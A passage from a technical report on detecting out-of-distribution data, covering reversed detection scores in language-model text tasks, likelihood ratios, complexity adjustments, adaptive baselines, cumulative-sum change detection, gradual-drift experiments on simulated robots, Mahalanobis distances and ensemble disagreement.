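Saghir chose these features from 21 candidates using labeled development data and kept them fixed. The score is a text's weighted distance from the average of 200 to 250 reference texts. "Unfamiliar" here means different from those references, not absent from the model's training data. In the four main tasks, the OOD texts were toxic chatbot conversations, hateful tweets, spam text messages and jailbreak prompts (attempts to bypass a model's restrictions), and the ID texts were ordinary examples of the same kinds of text.

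### Matching texts by length

Some of these comparisons reflected differences in text length. In the Spam development data, the unfamiliar messages averaged 2.3 times the length of the ordinary ones. Saghir sorted the texts into bins by number of tokens and drew equal numbers of ID and OOD texts from each bin. With lengths matched this way, the AUROC of a rival score based on how much token states disperse and drift fell from 0.919 to 0.530 on Spam and from 0.836 to 0.455 on Jailbreak.

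Differences in length can also hide a useful signal. Another rival score, which measures how much a text's distance from the references fluctuates between layers, rose from 0.528 to 0.805 on Spam after length matching. But matching kept only 30% of the valid Spam messages, so part of any change may come from testing a different set of messages.

Matching for length had little effect on the AUROC of the nine-feature distance on the tasks where it was reversed. On the HateSpeech development data, the AUROC was 0.379 before matching and 0.395 after, so length did not explain the reversal.

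### Informative features with a reversed score

On separate HateSpeech data, with lengths matched, the distance had an AUROC of 0.444. Saghir also trained a linear classifier on the same nine features, using labeled development examples, which reached 0.644. The features therefore contained information about the difference, but distance from the reference tended to rank the texts in the wrong order. On toxic conversations, the classifier reached 0.656 and the distance 0.457.

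To test whether spread was responsible, Saghir moved every OOD point toward or away from the OOD center until the OOD spread term equaled the ID one. Neither the center nor the ID scores changed. The table gives the differences between OOD and ID before this intervention, and the AUROC before and after it:

| Task | Difference in center term | Difference in spread term | AUROC before | AUROC with equal spread |
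|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateSpeech | +0.38 | −2.08 | 0.444 | 0.545 |
| ToxicChat | +0.73 | −2.44 | 0.457 | 0.572 |
| Jailbreak | +4.06 | −1.08 | 0.657 | 0.685 |
| Spam | +5.09 | +4.34 | 0.742 | 0.636 |
| Civil Comments (toxic online comments) | +0.18 | −0.53 | 0.467 | 0.488 |

The OOD center was farther away in every task. Equalizing the spread removed the reversal for HateSpeech and ToxicChat, but it lowered the AUROC for Spam, where the wider spread had been helping. For Civil Comments, it made the average squared distance larger for OOD texts than for ID texts, but the AUROC stayed below 0.5 because an average doesn't determine how individual pairs rank. Equalizing the spread requires knowing which texts are OOD, so it can help diagnose a detector's errors but can't correct them while the detector is in use.

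Many datasets showed no clear reversal. Jailbreak and Spam were not reversed, and of ten other datasets that Saghir had processed earlier, five had AUROCs clearly above 0.5 and five were inconclusive. The evidence for reversal is strongest on Civil Comments and on a test with ironic tweets (AUROC 0.435), because Saghir fixed the features and the direction of the score before extracting the test data. The held-out ToxicChat result is weaker because its 95% interval, 0.374 to 0.540, includes 0.5. Across the four main tasks and five language models, the AUROC stayed on the same side of 0.5 in 19 of 20 comparisons.

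Saghir also measured actual prediction error, the average −log *p* of the next token. On length-matched Spam development data, prediction error had an AUROC of 0.298, while the trajectory distance reached 0.867. Spam was easier to predict than ordinary text messages, perhaps because it relies on stock phrases. On HateSpeech, prediction error had the higher AUROC, at 0.556 compared with 0.398 for the distance. One signal's AUROC can therefore fall below 0.5 while the other's stays above it, even for the same texts and the same model.

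The reversal that *AP-OOD* found for generated summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles also appears in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022).

### Skin lesions

A reversal in medical images may have a more specific cause. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (Tran, 2026) examined 13 saved versions of a network that classifies skin lesions. The reference data came from ISIC, a public archive of lesion images, and the new domain was PAD-UFES, which includes smartphone photographs. Each image's score was the squared Mahalanobis distance from the network's 16-number internal summary of the image to the nearest class center.

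PAD-UFES, the new domain, had a smaller median distance than the ISIC test images in all 13 versions. Depending on the training setting, the pooled medians were 8.1 to 9.0 for PAD-UFES and 13.2 to 14.1 for ISIC. The distance score had an average AUROC of 0.40, and seven other scores, some not based on distance, averaged 0.39 to 0.45. Classifiers that used the same summaries but were trained on labeled examples from both collections reached 0.72 to 0.81.

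However, the network had processed PAD-UFES images during training, without their diagnoses, and had learned to produce summaries that hid which collection an image came from. In a network trained without this procedure, distance scores averaged 0.83. That network also had a different design and a much larger summary, so the comparison can't establish whether the training procedure caused the difference. The result is a reason for caution about using distance scores after this kind of training, but it isn't evidence that new medical domains usually have smaller distances.

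### Two-sided scores

A *two-sided score* treats unusually small errors as suspicious too, by measuring how far a value is from its average on familiar data in either direction. When the variance falls by 20% in all the robot's channels, a two-sided version of the weighted squared error has an AUROC of about 0.66 for one step, compared with 0.19 for the ordinary score. When the variance rises by 20%, the two-sided version has an AUROC of about 0.68, compared with 0.77 for the ordinary score. The two-sided score does better than chance in both cases, but it is less sensitive to increases than the ordinary score because it also flags familiar data with unusually low scores.

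*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) gives a theoretical reason for flagging low scores. For Gaussian errors, the single most likely outcome is zero error in all 64 channels. Yet familiar steps almost never come close to this, because their weighted squared errors sum to 64 on average, with a standard deviation of about 11. The values that familiar data usually take form the *typical set*, and a step with almost no error lies outside it.

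The typicality test averages −log *p* over a batch of items, subtracts the average for the training data, and takes the absolute value. It sets a threshold by repeatedly resampling batches of held-out ID data. For one step of Gaussian errors with fixed precisions, the typicality score is half the absolute difference between the weighted squared error and 64, so it ranks steps exactly as the two-sided score does.

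With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. On CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs but more categories, it flagged only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images in each.

Saghir tried a related correction on the trajectory distances, flagging any distance that was rare among the reference texts, whether large or small. The AUROC for Civil Comments rose from 0.468 to 0.502, which removed the reversal but left detection near chance. For Spam it fell from 0.831 to 0.691. In a separate test, a flexible curve fitted to the distances with labeled data reached only 0.547 on HateSpeech, although such a curve can flag both large and small distances. Most of the information that the nine features held about these texts was missing from the distance alone.

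### When the score distributions coincide

A two-sided score fails completely if the original score has the same distribution in both domains. Any quantity calculated from that score alone, including its distance from the familiar average, then has the same distribution in both, so the AUROC is 0.5. In the earlier motor-current example, a smoother floor and less accurate predictions left the error variance at 0.04. The two-sided score would fail there if the errors also kept the same distribution.

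Nalisnick and colleagues trained PixelCNN on pictures of clothing and tested it on NotMNIST, a set of images of letters. The likelihoods of the two sets overlapped almost perfectly. With batches of 25, the typicality test flagged 1% of the letter batches and 5% of the clothing batches. Larger batches can't help when the likelihoods don't differ.

The same letters were easy to detect with a different model or a different test. The typicality test flagged 99% of pairs when the likelihoods came from a variational autoencoder. A test that compared richer features of the images under PixelCNN flagged every batch of ten.

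A two-sided score helps when the AUROC is near 0.5 because some OOD scores are unusually high and others unusually low, as seemed to be the case for the annual reports. For example, if ID and OOD scores are both Gaussian with the same mean, but the OOD scores have twice the standard deviation, the ordinary AUROC is 0.5 and the two-sided AUROC is 0.70.

### Subtracting what a background model explains

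A likelihood ratio compares the main model with a second model. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that features shared by many domains, such as plain backgrounds, can dominate the likelihood. In their clothing images, the share of black pixels correlated with the log-likelihood at 0.85. They trained a *background model* on ID data after randomly replacing some of the values, typically 10% to 20%. This destroys the specific patterns but keeps the general statistics. The score is the main model's log-likelihood minus the background model's, and low values indicate unfamiliar data.

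For the robot, the background model could predict that every reading will repeat the previous one. Suppose that in the home warehouse, the squared error in one channel averages 1 for the trained model and 3 for this simple model. In the new building, where the robot is parked, the averages are 0.3 and 0.2. The trained model's error has fallen, but it has gone from a third of the simple model's error to 1.5 times it, so comparing the two would reveal the new building.

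The ratio corrected the image reversals almost completely. With clothing as ID data and handwritten digits as OOD, the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994. With CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD, it rose from 0.095 to 0.930. The improvement was smaller for DNA sequences from newly discovered classes of bacteria, where the AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.755. Classes genetically closer to the training data tended to be harder to detect.

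The method works only if both models capture the shared features equally well. Ren and colleagues chose the replacement rate using a separate set of OOD data, but found that simulated OOD data could also be used. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) notes that a background model can be hard to construct and adds computation. For text, a suitable background model may already exist. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) compares a fine-tuned language model with the general model it came from, so no further training is needed.

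### Adjusting for complexity

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) use an ordinary file compressor instead of a second trained model. To show how strongly simplicity affects likelihood, they averaged the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single color. The likelihood rose at every stage. Their score subtracts an image's compressed size from its negative log-likelihood, both in bits per dimension, so a simple image needs a very low negative log-likelihood to count as familiar.

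These are the AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10:

| OOD data | Glow, likelihood | Glow, adjusted | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-color images | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet (varied photographs) | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

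The adjustment works very well when the new images are much simpler than the training images. It does little for CIFAR-100, whose photographs are similar in complexity to the training images. The last row should be about 0.5, because those images come from the same distribution as the training data. Serrà and colleagues used the training images as the ID items, so Glow's 0.736 on CIFAR-100 may partly reflect that the model had already seen the ID images.

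Another way to offset simplicity is to add noise. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, added increasing amounts of random noise to images of house numbers and none to CIFAR-10. Glow's AUROC rose steadily from a very low value to nearly 1. In practice, we don't know in advance which images are OOD, so their method uses a separate image network to measure each input's similarity to the ID data and adds more noise to less similar inputs.

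The method worked about as well when Kim and Yoon discarded the image and gave Glow only the noise. The likelihood then reflected only the amount of noise, which the similarity measurement had set. In that version, all the detector's information about the image came from the separate network's features rather than from how well Glow modeled the image.

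## Gradual change and baselines that adapt

Most of the detectors described so far compare new errors with fixed reference statistics. After a year of service, the robot's bearings have worn and some of its sensors are new, so the old statistics may set off alarms constantly. Updating the baseline with new data stops those alarms. But the baseline then also adapts to shifts that the detector should find, and a slow enough shift may never set off an alarm.

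### How an adapting precision hides a lasting shift

Suppose the detector weights each squared error by a running precision instead of a reference precision, using the moving average described earlier with a decay of 0.95. On familiar data, the weighted error averages about 1 in each channel. Then the error variance doubles and stays doubled. After *k* steps, the running variance averages 2 − 0.95ᵏ times its old value, so the weighted error (ignoring noise in the estimate) averages

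2 / (2 − 0.95ᵏ).

| Steps since the change | Running variance | Weighted error, running precision | Weighted error, fixed precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 14 | 1.51 | 1.32 | 2 |
| 30 | 1.79 | 1.12 | 2 |
| 60 | 1.95 | 1.02 | 2 |

At ten steps a second, the score is almost normal again after six seconds, although the errors have not shrunk. The precision has halved and stays at that level, so the detector can still find the shift by comparing the running variance with a fixed reference variance, as the log variance ratio does.

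Gradual change may never raise the weighted error noticeably. If the variance grows by a small fraction *g* at every step, the running variance trails slightly behind it, and the weighted error settles at about 1 + 20*g* for a decay of 0.95. If the variance doubles every hour, *g* is about 0.00002 and the weighted error averages 1.0004, even after ten hours, when the variance is 1,024 times its original value.

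Kalman filters can hide faults in the same way. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) suggests that when a sensor becomes unreliable, the filter should increase that sensor's noise variance to give its measurements less weight. This protects the position estimate, but it also makes the faulty sensor's errors look more normal, because the normalized innovation squared divides by a covariance that includes the noise variance.

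A filter can absorb a slow fault even if its noise levels are fixed. In *A Performance Analysis of a Tightly Coupled GPS/Inertial System*, Lee and O'Laughlin simulated an aircraft that combines satellite navigation with inertial sensors. They added a steadily growing error to one satellite's distance measurement and left out random noise to isolate the error's effect. When the error grew by 2 meters per second, the innovation rose well beyond its usual spread. At 0.2 meters per second or less, the innovation stayed within about one or two standard deviations because the filter absorbed the drift into its estimates of position and velocity.

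Two other tests detected an error growing at 0.1 meters per second, but only after about 25 minutes, when it had reached 150 meters. One test averages the innovations over periods of up to 30 minutes. The other compares the position calculated from all the satellites with positions that each leave out a different satellite, so one of those positions never uses the faulty signal.

### Fixed, paired and frozen baselines

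With a fixed reference, a shift remains visible for as long as it lasts, but so do harmless changes, and any error in the original estimates is permanent. Huberts, Goedhart and Does (2022), in *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning*, studied the effect of such errors on control charts, which factories use to monitor measurements such as the torque on a bolt. With 50 reference observations, the alarm limits had to be 3.61 estimated standard deviations from the mean to keep false alarms acceptably rare. With another 115 observations, 3.26 was enough. The updated limits were more accurate on average than the original ones even when all 115 came from a process whose mean had already shifted by a quarter of a standard deviation.

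With 500 or more reference observations, however, updating often made detection worse. The robot collects 500 readings in under a minute, so it has little to gain from updating to make up for a small reference sample. Its reference data are more likely to be inadequate because they cover too few floors, loads and routes.

A detector without a stored reference can compare a moving average that adapts quickly with one that adapts slowly. *NEWMA* (Keriven, Garreau and Poli, 2018) raises an alarm when two such averages of the same data are too far apart, and it does not need to store readings. With decays of 0.95 and 0.999, it in effect compares the last 78 steps with everything before them.

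If the robot's error variance doubles suddenly, the fast average rises to about 1.85 times the slow one within seven seconds. As the slow average catches up, the ratio falls to 1.33 after 70 seconds and 1.03 after five minutes, so the shift stays detectable for minutes. But if the variance takes an hour to double, the ratio is only about 1.02. Noise in the fast average is typically about 3% even after pooling all 64 channels, so this drift would be very hard to detect.

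Another option is to update the baseline only while the data look normal. *Cautious learning* describes a rule that stops the updates when the monitor shows signs of a change. This rule detected early and small shifts considerably better than always updating or never updating.

Freezing the baseline works only if the detector detects a shift before the baseline absorbs it. Huberts and colleagues examined a rule that updates the baseline once the sum of squared standardized deviations since the last update is less than 1.5*d* − 50, where *d* is the number of observations since then. On normal data, each squared deviation averages about 1, so the first update comes after about 100 observations. If the mean shifts by half a standard deviation, each averages 1.25, and the update comes after about 200. A simple chart with one false alarm per 500 observations takes 202 observations on average to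 detect that shift. In simulations with one false alarm per 370 observations, more than 60% of the charts absorbed the shift before raising an alarm.

A 25% rise in a channel's error variance also makes the squared deviations average 1.25, so the same arithmetic applies. A second drawback of freezing is that a false alarm also stops the updates. Someone then has to decide when to restart them and whether to include the data collected in the meantime.

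Some systems do the opposite and adapt faster after an alarm. Gustafsson, in *Statistical Signal Processing Approaches to Fault Detection*, describes a filter that estimates road friction from the slip of a car's wheels. A slow filter is accurate but warns the driver too late, and a fast one is too noisy, so the filter is normally slow and speeds up when a detector reports a change. This is a good way to estimate friction, but the new road surface quickly becomes the baseline, and the alarm is then the only record of the change.

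### When the model learns from the new data

If the predictive model keeps learning after deployment, even a fixed reference can fail, because the errors shrink. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) used prediction errors to decide when to train a robot's world model further on new data. Their detector averaged the error over all state variables and triggered training when this average was more than three standard deviations from a rolling mean.

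In one test, a model was trained on a simulated car and then moved to a real one. Its errors surged and the car drove jerkily. About 40,000 steps later, the errors had fallen most of the way back to their level in simulation, although the model was still on the real car. A detector switched on at that point would have detected little wrong.

The researchers then put socks on the car's rear wheels to reduce their grip. The reward (a measure of how well the car drove) fell by about 20%, but the average prediction error barely rose. The error in predicting how fast the car was turning peaked clearly, but averaging over all the variables probably diluted this peak.

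Some models learn even faster. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) updates a latent world model every time it replans a robot's movements, usually with a single training step on the five most recent transitions. This nearly doubled the success rate at pushing blocks of unfamiliar shapes. In example episodes with an unfamiliar shape, noisy images or a changed color, it also reduced the prediction loss, the signal an error-based detector depends on.

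The updates also substantially improved performance on familiar shapes. If learning reduces errors on familiar data, reference statistics from the original model become too loose. Suppose the error variance falls to 0.8 times its reference value. A later shift that raises it by 25% then brings it back to the reference value, and the weighted error looks normal.

A frozen copy of the original model avoids both problems, because its errors remain comparable with the old reference statistics, but it requires running a second model. AdaJEPA resets to its original weights at the start of each episode, so the first errors of an episode are also free of masking. Wang and colleagues did not test either signal as a detector.

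*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) is instead about whether a model that keeps adapting still works. Its monitor tracks classifiers, including image classifiers, that update themselves on unlabeled data. It compares an estimate of their running error rate with the original model's error rate on its original data, and raises an alarm only when the estimate is higher by more than a chosen tolerance, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. It can catch failed adaptation, which sometimes reduces accuracy to near zero without any other warning. The monitor isn't an OOD detector, because it correctly raises no alarm when the model adapts successfully to a new domain.

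### Cumulative sums

A moving average gradually forgets old evidence. A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, adds up evidence of a change for as long as it keeps arriving. To detect a rise in error variance, it works as follows:

1. Choose a variance ratio *r* to look for, such as 1.5, and fix the reference precisions.
2. At each step, calculate the logarithm of how many times more likely the errors are under the raised variance than under the reference variance.
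3. Add this number to a running total. If the total is negative, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

For 64 independent Gaussian errors with a weighted squared error of *Q*, the number to add is

½ · [(1 − 1/*r*) · *Q* − 64 ln *r*].

At *r* = 1.5, this is (*Q* − 77.85)/6. Familiar data have an average *Q* of 64 and lower the total by 2.3 per step on average. When the variance is 1.5 times normal, *Q* averages 96 and the total rises by 3.0 per step. With a threshold of 9.21, six steps might go like this:

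| Step | Weighted squared error | Amount added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | −2.98 | 0 |
| 2 | 70 | −1.31 | 0 |
| 3 | 95 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| 4 | 100 | 3.69 | 6.55 |
| 5 | 92 | 2.36 | 8.91 |
| 6 | 98 | 3.36 | 12.27 (alarm) |

Without the reset, an hour of familiar data would push the total down to about −83,000, and the total would then take about 46 minutes of shifted data just to get back to zero.

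Gustafsson gives a version that doesn't require a likelihood. It subtracts the normal average from each squared error, divides by the variance of the squared error, and subtracts a small allowance before adding the result to the total.

The average delay before an alarm is roughly

ln(mean number of steps between false alarms) / (KL divergence per step).

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) treats the detection delay as the number of steps it takes for accumulated evidence of a change to reach a threshold. After the change, each step adds evidence equal on average to the KL divergence between the new and old distributions. To keep false alarms down to one per 10,000 steps, the threshold has to be about ln(10,000), or 9.21.

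For the robot's 64 channels, the divergence per step is 32(*r* − 1 − ln *r*), which uses the same function of the variance ratio as the likelihood-ratio test described earlier. The formula gives these delays:

| Variance ratio *r* | KL divergence per step | Delay, one false alarm per 10,000 steps | Delay, one false alarm per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.03 | 3 steps | 5 steps |
| 1.2 | 0.57 | 16 steps | 24 steps |
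| 1.1 | 0.15 | 61 steps | 91 steps |
| 1.05 | 0.039 | 240 steps | 350 steps |

At ten steps a second, one false alarm per 10,000 steps means one about every 17 minutes. Reducing that to one a day lengthens the detection delay by only about half, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. The size of the shift affects the delay far more than the false-alarm rate does.

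A cumulative sum can also monitor a single channel. If the variance of the motor-current errors quadruples, a sum for that channel alone takes about 11 steps to raise an alarm. Running one sum for each of the 64 channels requires a higher threshold to keep the overall false-alarm rate the same, which lengthens the delay to only about 17 steps.

According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, he proved in 1971 that no method has a shorter worst-case average delay than the cumulative sum in the limit of very rare false alarms. But its advantage over simpler methods can be modest. *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (2009) cites a result that the best moving average takes 23% longer than a cumulative sum to detect a change in the mean of Gaussian data. That moving average has a known baseline,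 so masking doesn't affect it.

Cumulative sums with fixed precisions can also detect gradual change. If the variance doubles over an hour, a sum designed for *r* = 1.05 starts to rise steadily after about two minutes, when the variance is 2.5% above normal. It should raise an alarm after about three and a half minutes, at 4% above normal. With running precisions, the weighted errors would average 1.0004 and the sum would never rise steadily.

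These delays are for independent errors with known distributions. Delays can be much longer on real data, as in Itkin's own application, which used 33 signals per token to detect when a language model starts making things up. The method is the same as for OOD detection, although the task is different. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula gave a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens, while a cumulative sum that treated the signals as independent Gaussians took 41. Itkin attributes the gap to the wrong likelihood model. A recurrent neural network reduced the delay to 11–13 tokens for the cases it caught, but every detector missed more than two-thirds of the cases.

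### The Boiling Frog experiment

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, found that a world model's errors revealed most of the abrupt changes they tested, such as a 50% increase in gravity. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, tested gradual changes on four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant). Hong added a drift to the robot's velocity readings from step 300 of each episode, which lasted up to 1,000 steps. A linear drift of intensity *ε* grew by *ε* at every step, and a periodic drift followed a sine wave with a peak of *ε* and a period of 100 steps. The intensities ranged from 0.0001 to 0.5.

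The raw signal was the squared length of the world model's error vector, without precision weighting. Hong compared it with its values before the drift, using three families of detectors:

- A z-score detector smoothed the signal with a moving average and measured how many standard deviations it was above normal.
- A variance detector measured how much the signal varied within a window of 50 steps.
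- A percentile detector compared unsmoothed values with the highest 1% or 5% of normal values.

The variance detector is closest to this report's subject, and at its most sensitive setting it detected the weakest drifts. But it tracks the variance of a single total, so it doesn't test the error variance or precision of each dimension. The sensitive setting also raised more false alarms in Hopper.

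For linear drift, all three families had a sharp threshold, with the detection rate rising from about 0% to about 100% over a narrow range of intensities. In HalfCheetah, the threshold for the z-score detector was between 0.0003 and 0.004 per step, depending on its settings. Hong describes weaker drifts as absorbed into normal variation. However, the baseline was fixed and the drift kept growing, so the tests may have ended before the drift was large enough to detect. A drift of 0.0001 per step reaches only 0.07 in the 700 steps available, but would reach 0.7 in 7,000.

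A more accurate model didn't detect weaker drifts. Enlarging the network's hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 units reduced HalfCheetah's normal error from 0.254 to 0.145, but the threshold barely changed. Hong explains that the z-score divides by the normal spread of the errors, so scaling the noise and the drift's effect by the same factor leaves the score unchanged. This explanation works only if a better model also responds less to the drift. Accuracy didn't predict the threshold across robots either, since Hopper had the lowest normal error and the highest threshold.

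Hopper, which balances on one leg, often fell before any alarm. At an intensity of 0.05, it fell after an average of 25 steps of drift, and no detector raised an alarm. Hong attributes this to the detectors needing about 50 steps of data, but that can't be the whole reason, because the percentile detector used windows of only five steps. Hopper was also unstable, and fell in about half of the episodes with almost no drift. Still, the result shows that a detector can have a good AUROC over whole episodes and be useless for preventing a fall.

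Hong also reports that cumulative sums raised false alarms in more than 95% of cases without drift, and concludes that they are fundamentally unsuited to world-model errors because the normal errors change over time. Mittag and colleagues' cumulative sum also failed on the lunar lander. Both results are good reasons to distrust the theoretical thresholds. But a higher threshold, set on held-out episodes, would reduce false alarms but delay detection, so a high false-alarm rate alone isn't enough to rule out the method.

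Hong's strongest claim is that periodic drift can't be detected from prediction errors. No detector responded to it at any intensity, and Hong argues that the positive and negative deviations cancel over each cycle. Squaring the errors prevents this cancellation. If a sine wave with a peak of 0.5 appeared in the robot's motor-current errors, their mean would stay at zero over a full cycle, but their mean square would rise from 0.04 to 0.165, which any of the variance scores described earlier would detect.

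The comparison with linear drift is also uneven, because at the same intensity linear drift grows to 700 times the sine wave's peak by the end of the episode, and its mean square is more than 300,000 times as large. At an intensity of 0.01 in HalfCheetah, linear drift reaches 7, while periodic drift never exceeds 0.01. Hong reports that in this setting linear drift raised the power of the error signal to about 200 times normal, while periodic drift left it at 0.8 times normal.

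The periodic drift may also have had little effect on the errors because it changes slowly. If the model receives the altered reading as input, it can carry most of the offset into its prediction of the next reading, which has nearly the same offset, so only the change between steps adds to the error. For a sine wave with a peak of 0.5 and a period of 100 steps, that change is at most about 0.03. A faster oscillation of the same size would produce larger errors.

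Hong reports detection rates close to zero for periodic drift in all four robots. This is hard to reconcile with the false alarms in Walker2d, which the detectors raised in 12% to 44% of episodes with almost no drift. Even a detector that could not detect the drift should have raised some false alarms in Walker2d.

A slow oscillation seems to be harder to detect than a steady drift of similar size, at least for these robots and models. A periodic drift of 0.5 has the same peak as a linear drift of about 0.0007 per step. The most sensitive z-score settings in HalfCheetah and Ant detected linear drifts of that size, but no detector responded to the periodic drift. Testing whether the oscillation is undetectable would require matching the two drifts by mean square and varying the period.

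## Other signals for detecting nearby domains

When a new domain produces the same errors as the training data, no choice of averaging window or baseline will reveal it. The detector then needs information that error variances leave out:

| What error variances leave out | Signal that uses it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Where the input lies relative to the training data | Distance between internal features | Stored feature statistics, sometimes class labels |
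| Whether other models would predict something else | Disagreement among an ensemble | Several trained models |
| The order and direction of the errors | Several statistics combined | More reference data, sometimes much more computing |
| What a particular shift looks like | A classifier trained on shifted examples | Examples of each shift |

A designer can also give up on detecting unfamiliar data and monitor whether the model is performing worse.

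### Distances between internal features

The distance between a new input's internal features and familiar ones is a separate signal from prediction error, because two inputs can have very different features and equally small prediction errors. With a classifier, the usual score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average. This score needs no OOD data, and it takes little computing because the network has already computed the features.

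In Mahalanobis distance, as in summed prediction errors, many uninformative dimensions can obscure a few informative ones. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this in a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, a dataset with similar subject matter. The CIFAR-10 images were clearly farther away than the CIFAR-100 images in the 120 directions in which the features varied most, but about equally far away in the remaining directions, which made up much of the total distance.

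Their remedy, the *relative Mahalanobis distance*, subtracts a second distance:

relative distance = distance to the nearest class − distance to the training data as a whole.

This is a likelihood ratio, with one Gaussian fitted to all the training data as the background model.

Suppose the robot's model has 64 independent features, and the familiar data come from driving and lifting. The first feature averages −3 during driving and 3 during lifting, with a variance of 1 around each average. The other 63 have the same distribution in both activities. In an unfamiliar activity, the first feature is always 0 and the others keep their usual distribution. The ordinary distance averages 64 on familiar data and 72 on the new activity, but the 63 shared features add so much noise that the AUROC is only about 0.69. Those 63 features contribute equally to both distances, so the subtraction removes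 their contribution. The relative distance averages 0 on familiar data and is 9 on the new activity, which gives an AUROC above 0.999.

The subtraction needs at least two labeled classes, because with only one class the two distances are identical and the score is always zero. Someone would first have to label the robot's logs as driving or lifting.

Ren and colleagues report these AUROCs:

| Familiar data and new data | Network | Ordinary distance | Relative distance |
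|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | Trained from scratch | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| Known and new classes of bacterial DNA | Trained from scratch | 0.531 | 0.690 |
| Supported and unsupported requests to a digital assistant | Pretrained only | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| The same requests | Pretrained, then fine-tuned | 0.979 | 0.976 |

Fine-tuning on the familiar classes removed the advantage for the assistant requests, perhaps because it had already suppressed the uninformative features. More training can also hurt detection. Between steps 50,000 and 500,000, the DNA network's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%, while the AUROC of the ordinary distance fell from 0.66 to 0.53.

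Later work on larger image models found the same dependence on training. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) compared the two distances on 12 models fine-tuned on ImageNet. Both had an average FPR95 of 37.2%. The relative distance helped most on models that were pretrained but not fine-tuned.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, attribute the uneven results to feature vectors whose lengths vary too much for a Gaussian to fit. To correct this, they divide each vector by its length. In Janiak and colleagues' comparison, this lowered the average FPR95 of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance from 37.2% to 36.0%. Adjusting the strength of the rescaling for each model, using only in-distribution data, lowered the average to 35.3%.

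These gains are small compared with the gap between near and far domains. Slides for *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* follow the usual convention of dividing the five test datasets into near and far by how closely their subjects resemble ImageNet's. With rescaled features, the ordinary distance had an FPR95 of 20.6% on the far datasets and 59.0% on the near ones, where the relative distance had 57.8%.

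Embedding distance doesn't always detect out-of-distribution text better than prediction error. In the *AP-OOD* test of Pythia-160M, it had a higher AUROC than perplexity on only one of five collections, the annual reports.

The best score can change with the network and the size of the shift. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 20 scores on image classifiers and sorted the new datasets by their distance from the training data, measured in the features of a separate network, CLIP. On convolutional networks, scores based on the classifier's raw outputs did best on near datasets, and scores based on feature geometry did best on farther ones. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the best scores were mostly those that measure how badly a simplified model reconstructs the features.

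They also trained a selector that uses measurements of a new network's features to shortlist scores, without any OOD data from that network. It halved the average shortfall from the ideal choice on near datasets, compared with always using the best single score. They tested this only between two families of convolutional networks.

### Disagreement among several models

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately for the same task, for example on different random samples of the data. The detector gives them all the same input and measures how much their predictions differ. Mittag and colleagues use the average squared distance between each model's prediction and the ensemble's mean prediction.

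Suppose five models predict the robot's next motor current as 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. Their mean is 1.0 and their disagreement, measured as variance, is 0.004. In a new building they predict 0.4, 0.8, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.6. The mean is still 1.0, so if the current turns out to be 1.0, the ensemble's prediction error is zero. But the disagreement is 0.172, 43 times as high.

Disagreement also separates ignorance from noise. On the "noisy TV", well-trained models all make large errors, but they agree with one another.

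Measuring disagreement requires training and running several models, and the gain is uncertain. In the lunar lander test, disagreement had a lower average AUROC than prediction error and wasn't the best detector for any of the nine faults. One reason is that the models receive only the current state and action, so a delayed sensor reading doesn't cause their predictions to diverge.

Models trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection in Remote Sensing* (2026) tested five independently trained classifiers on altered satellite images. The entropy of their averaged prediction was only 0.104 after a 90-degree rotation, where zero means complete certainty, and 0.165 with part of the image cut out. The paper's remedy is to blur training images and train the ensemble to disagree about them. This needs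 no OOD data, but it relies on blurring to stand in for shifts the designer hasn't seen.

The classifiers' confident agreement on the rotated images may be appropriate. A satellite photograph has no natural top, and if the classifiers still recognize the land use, the shift is harmless.

### Several statistics instead of one

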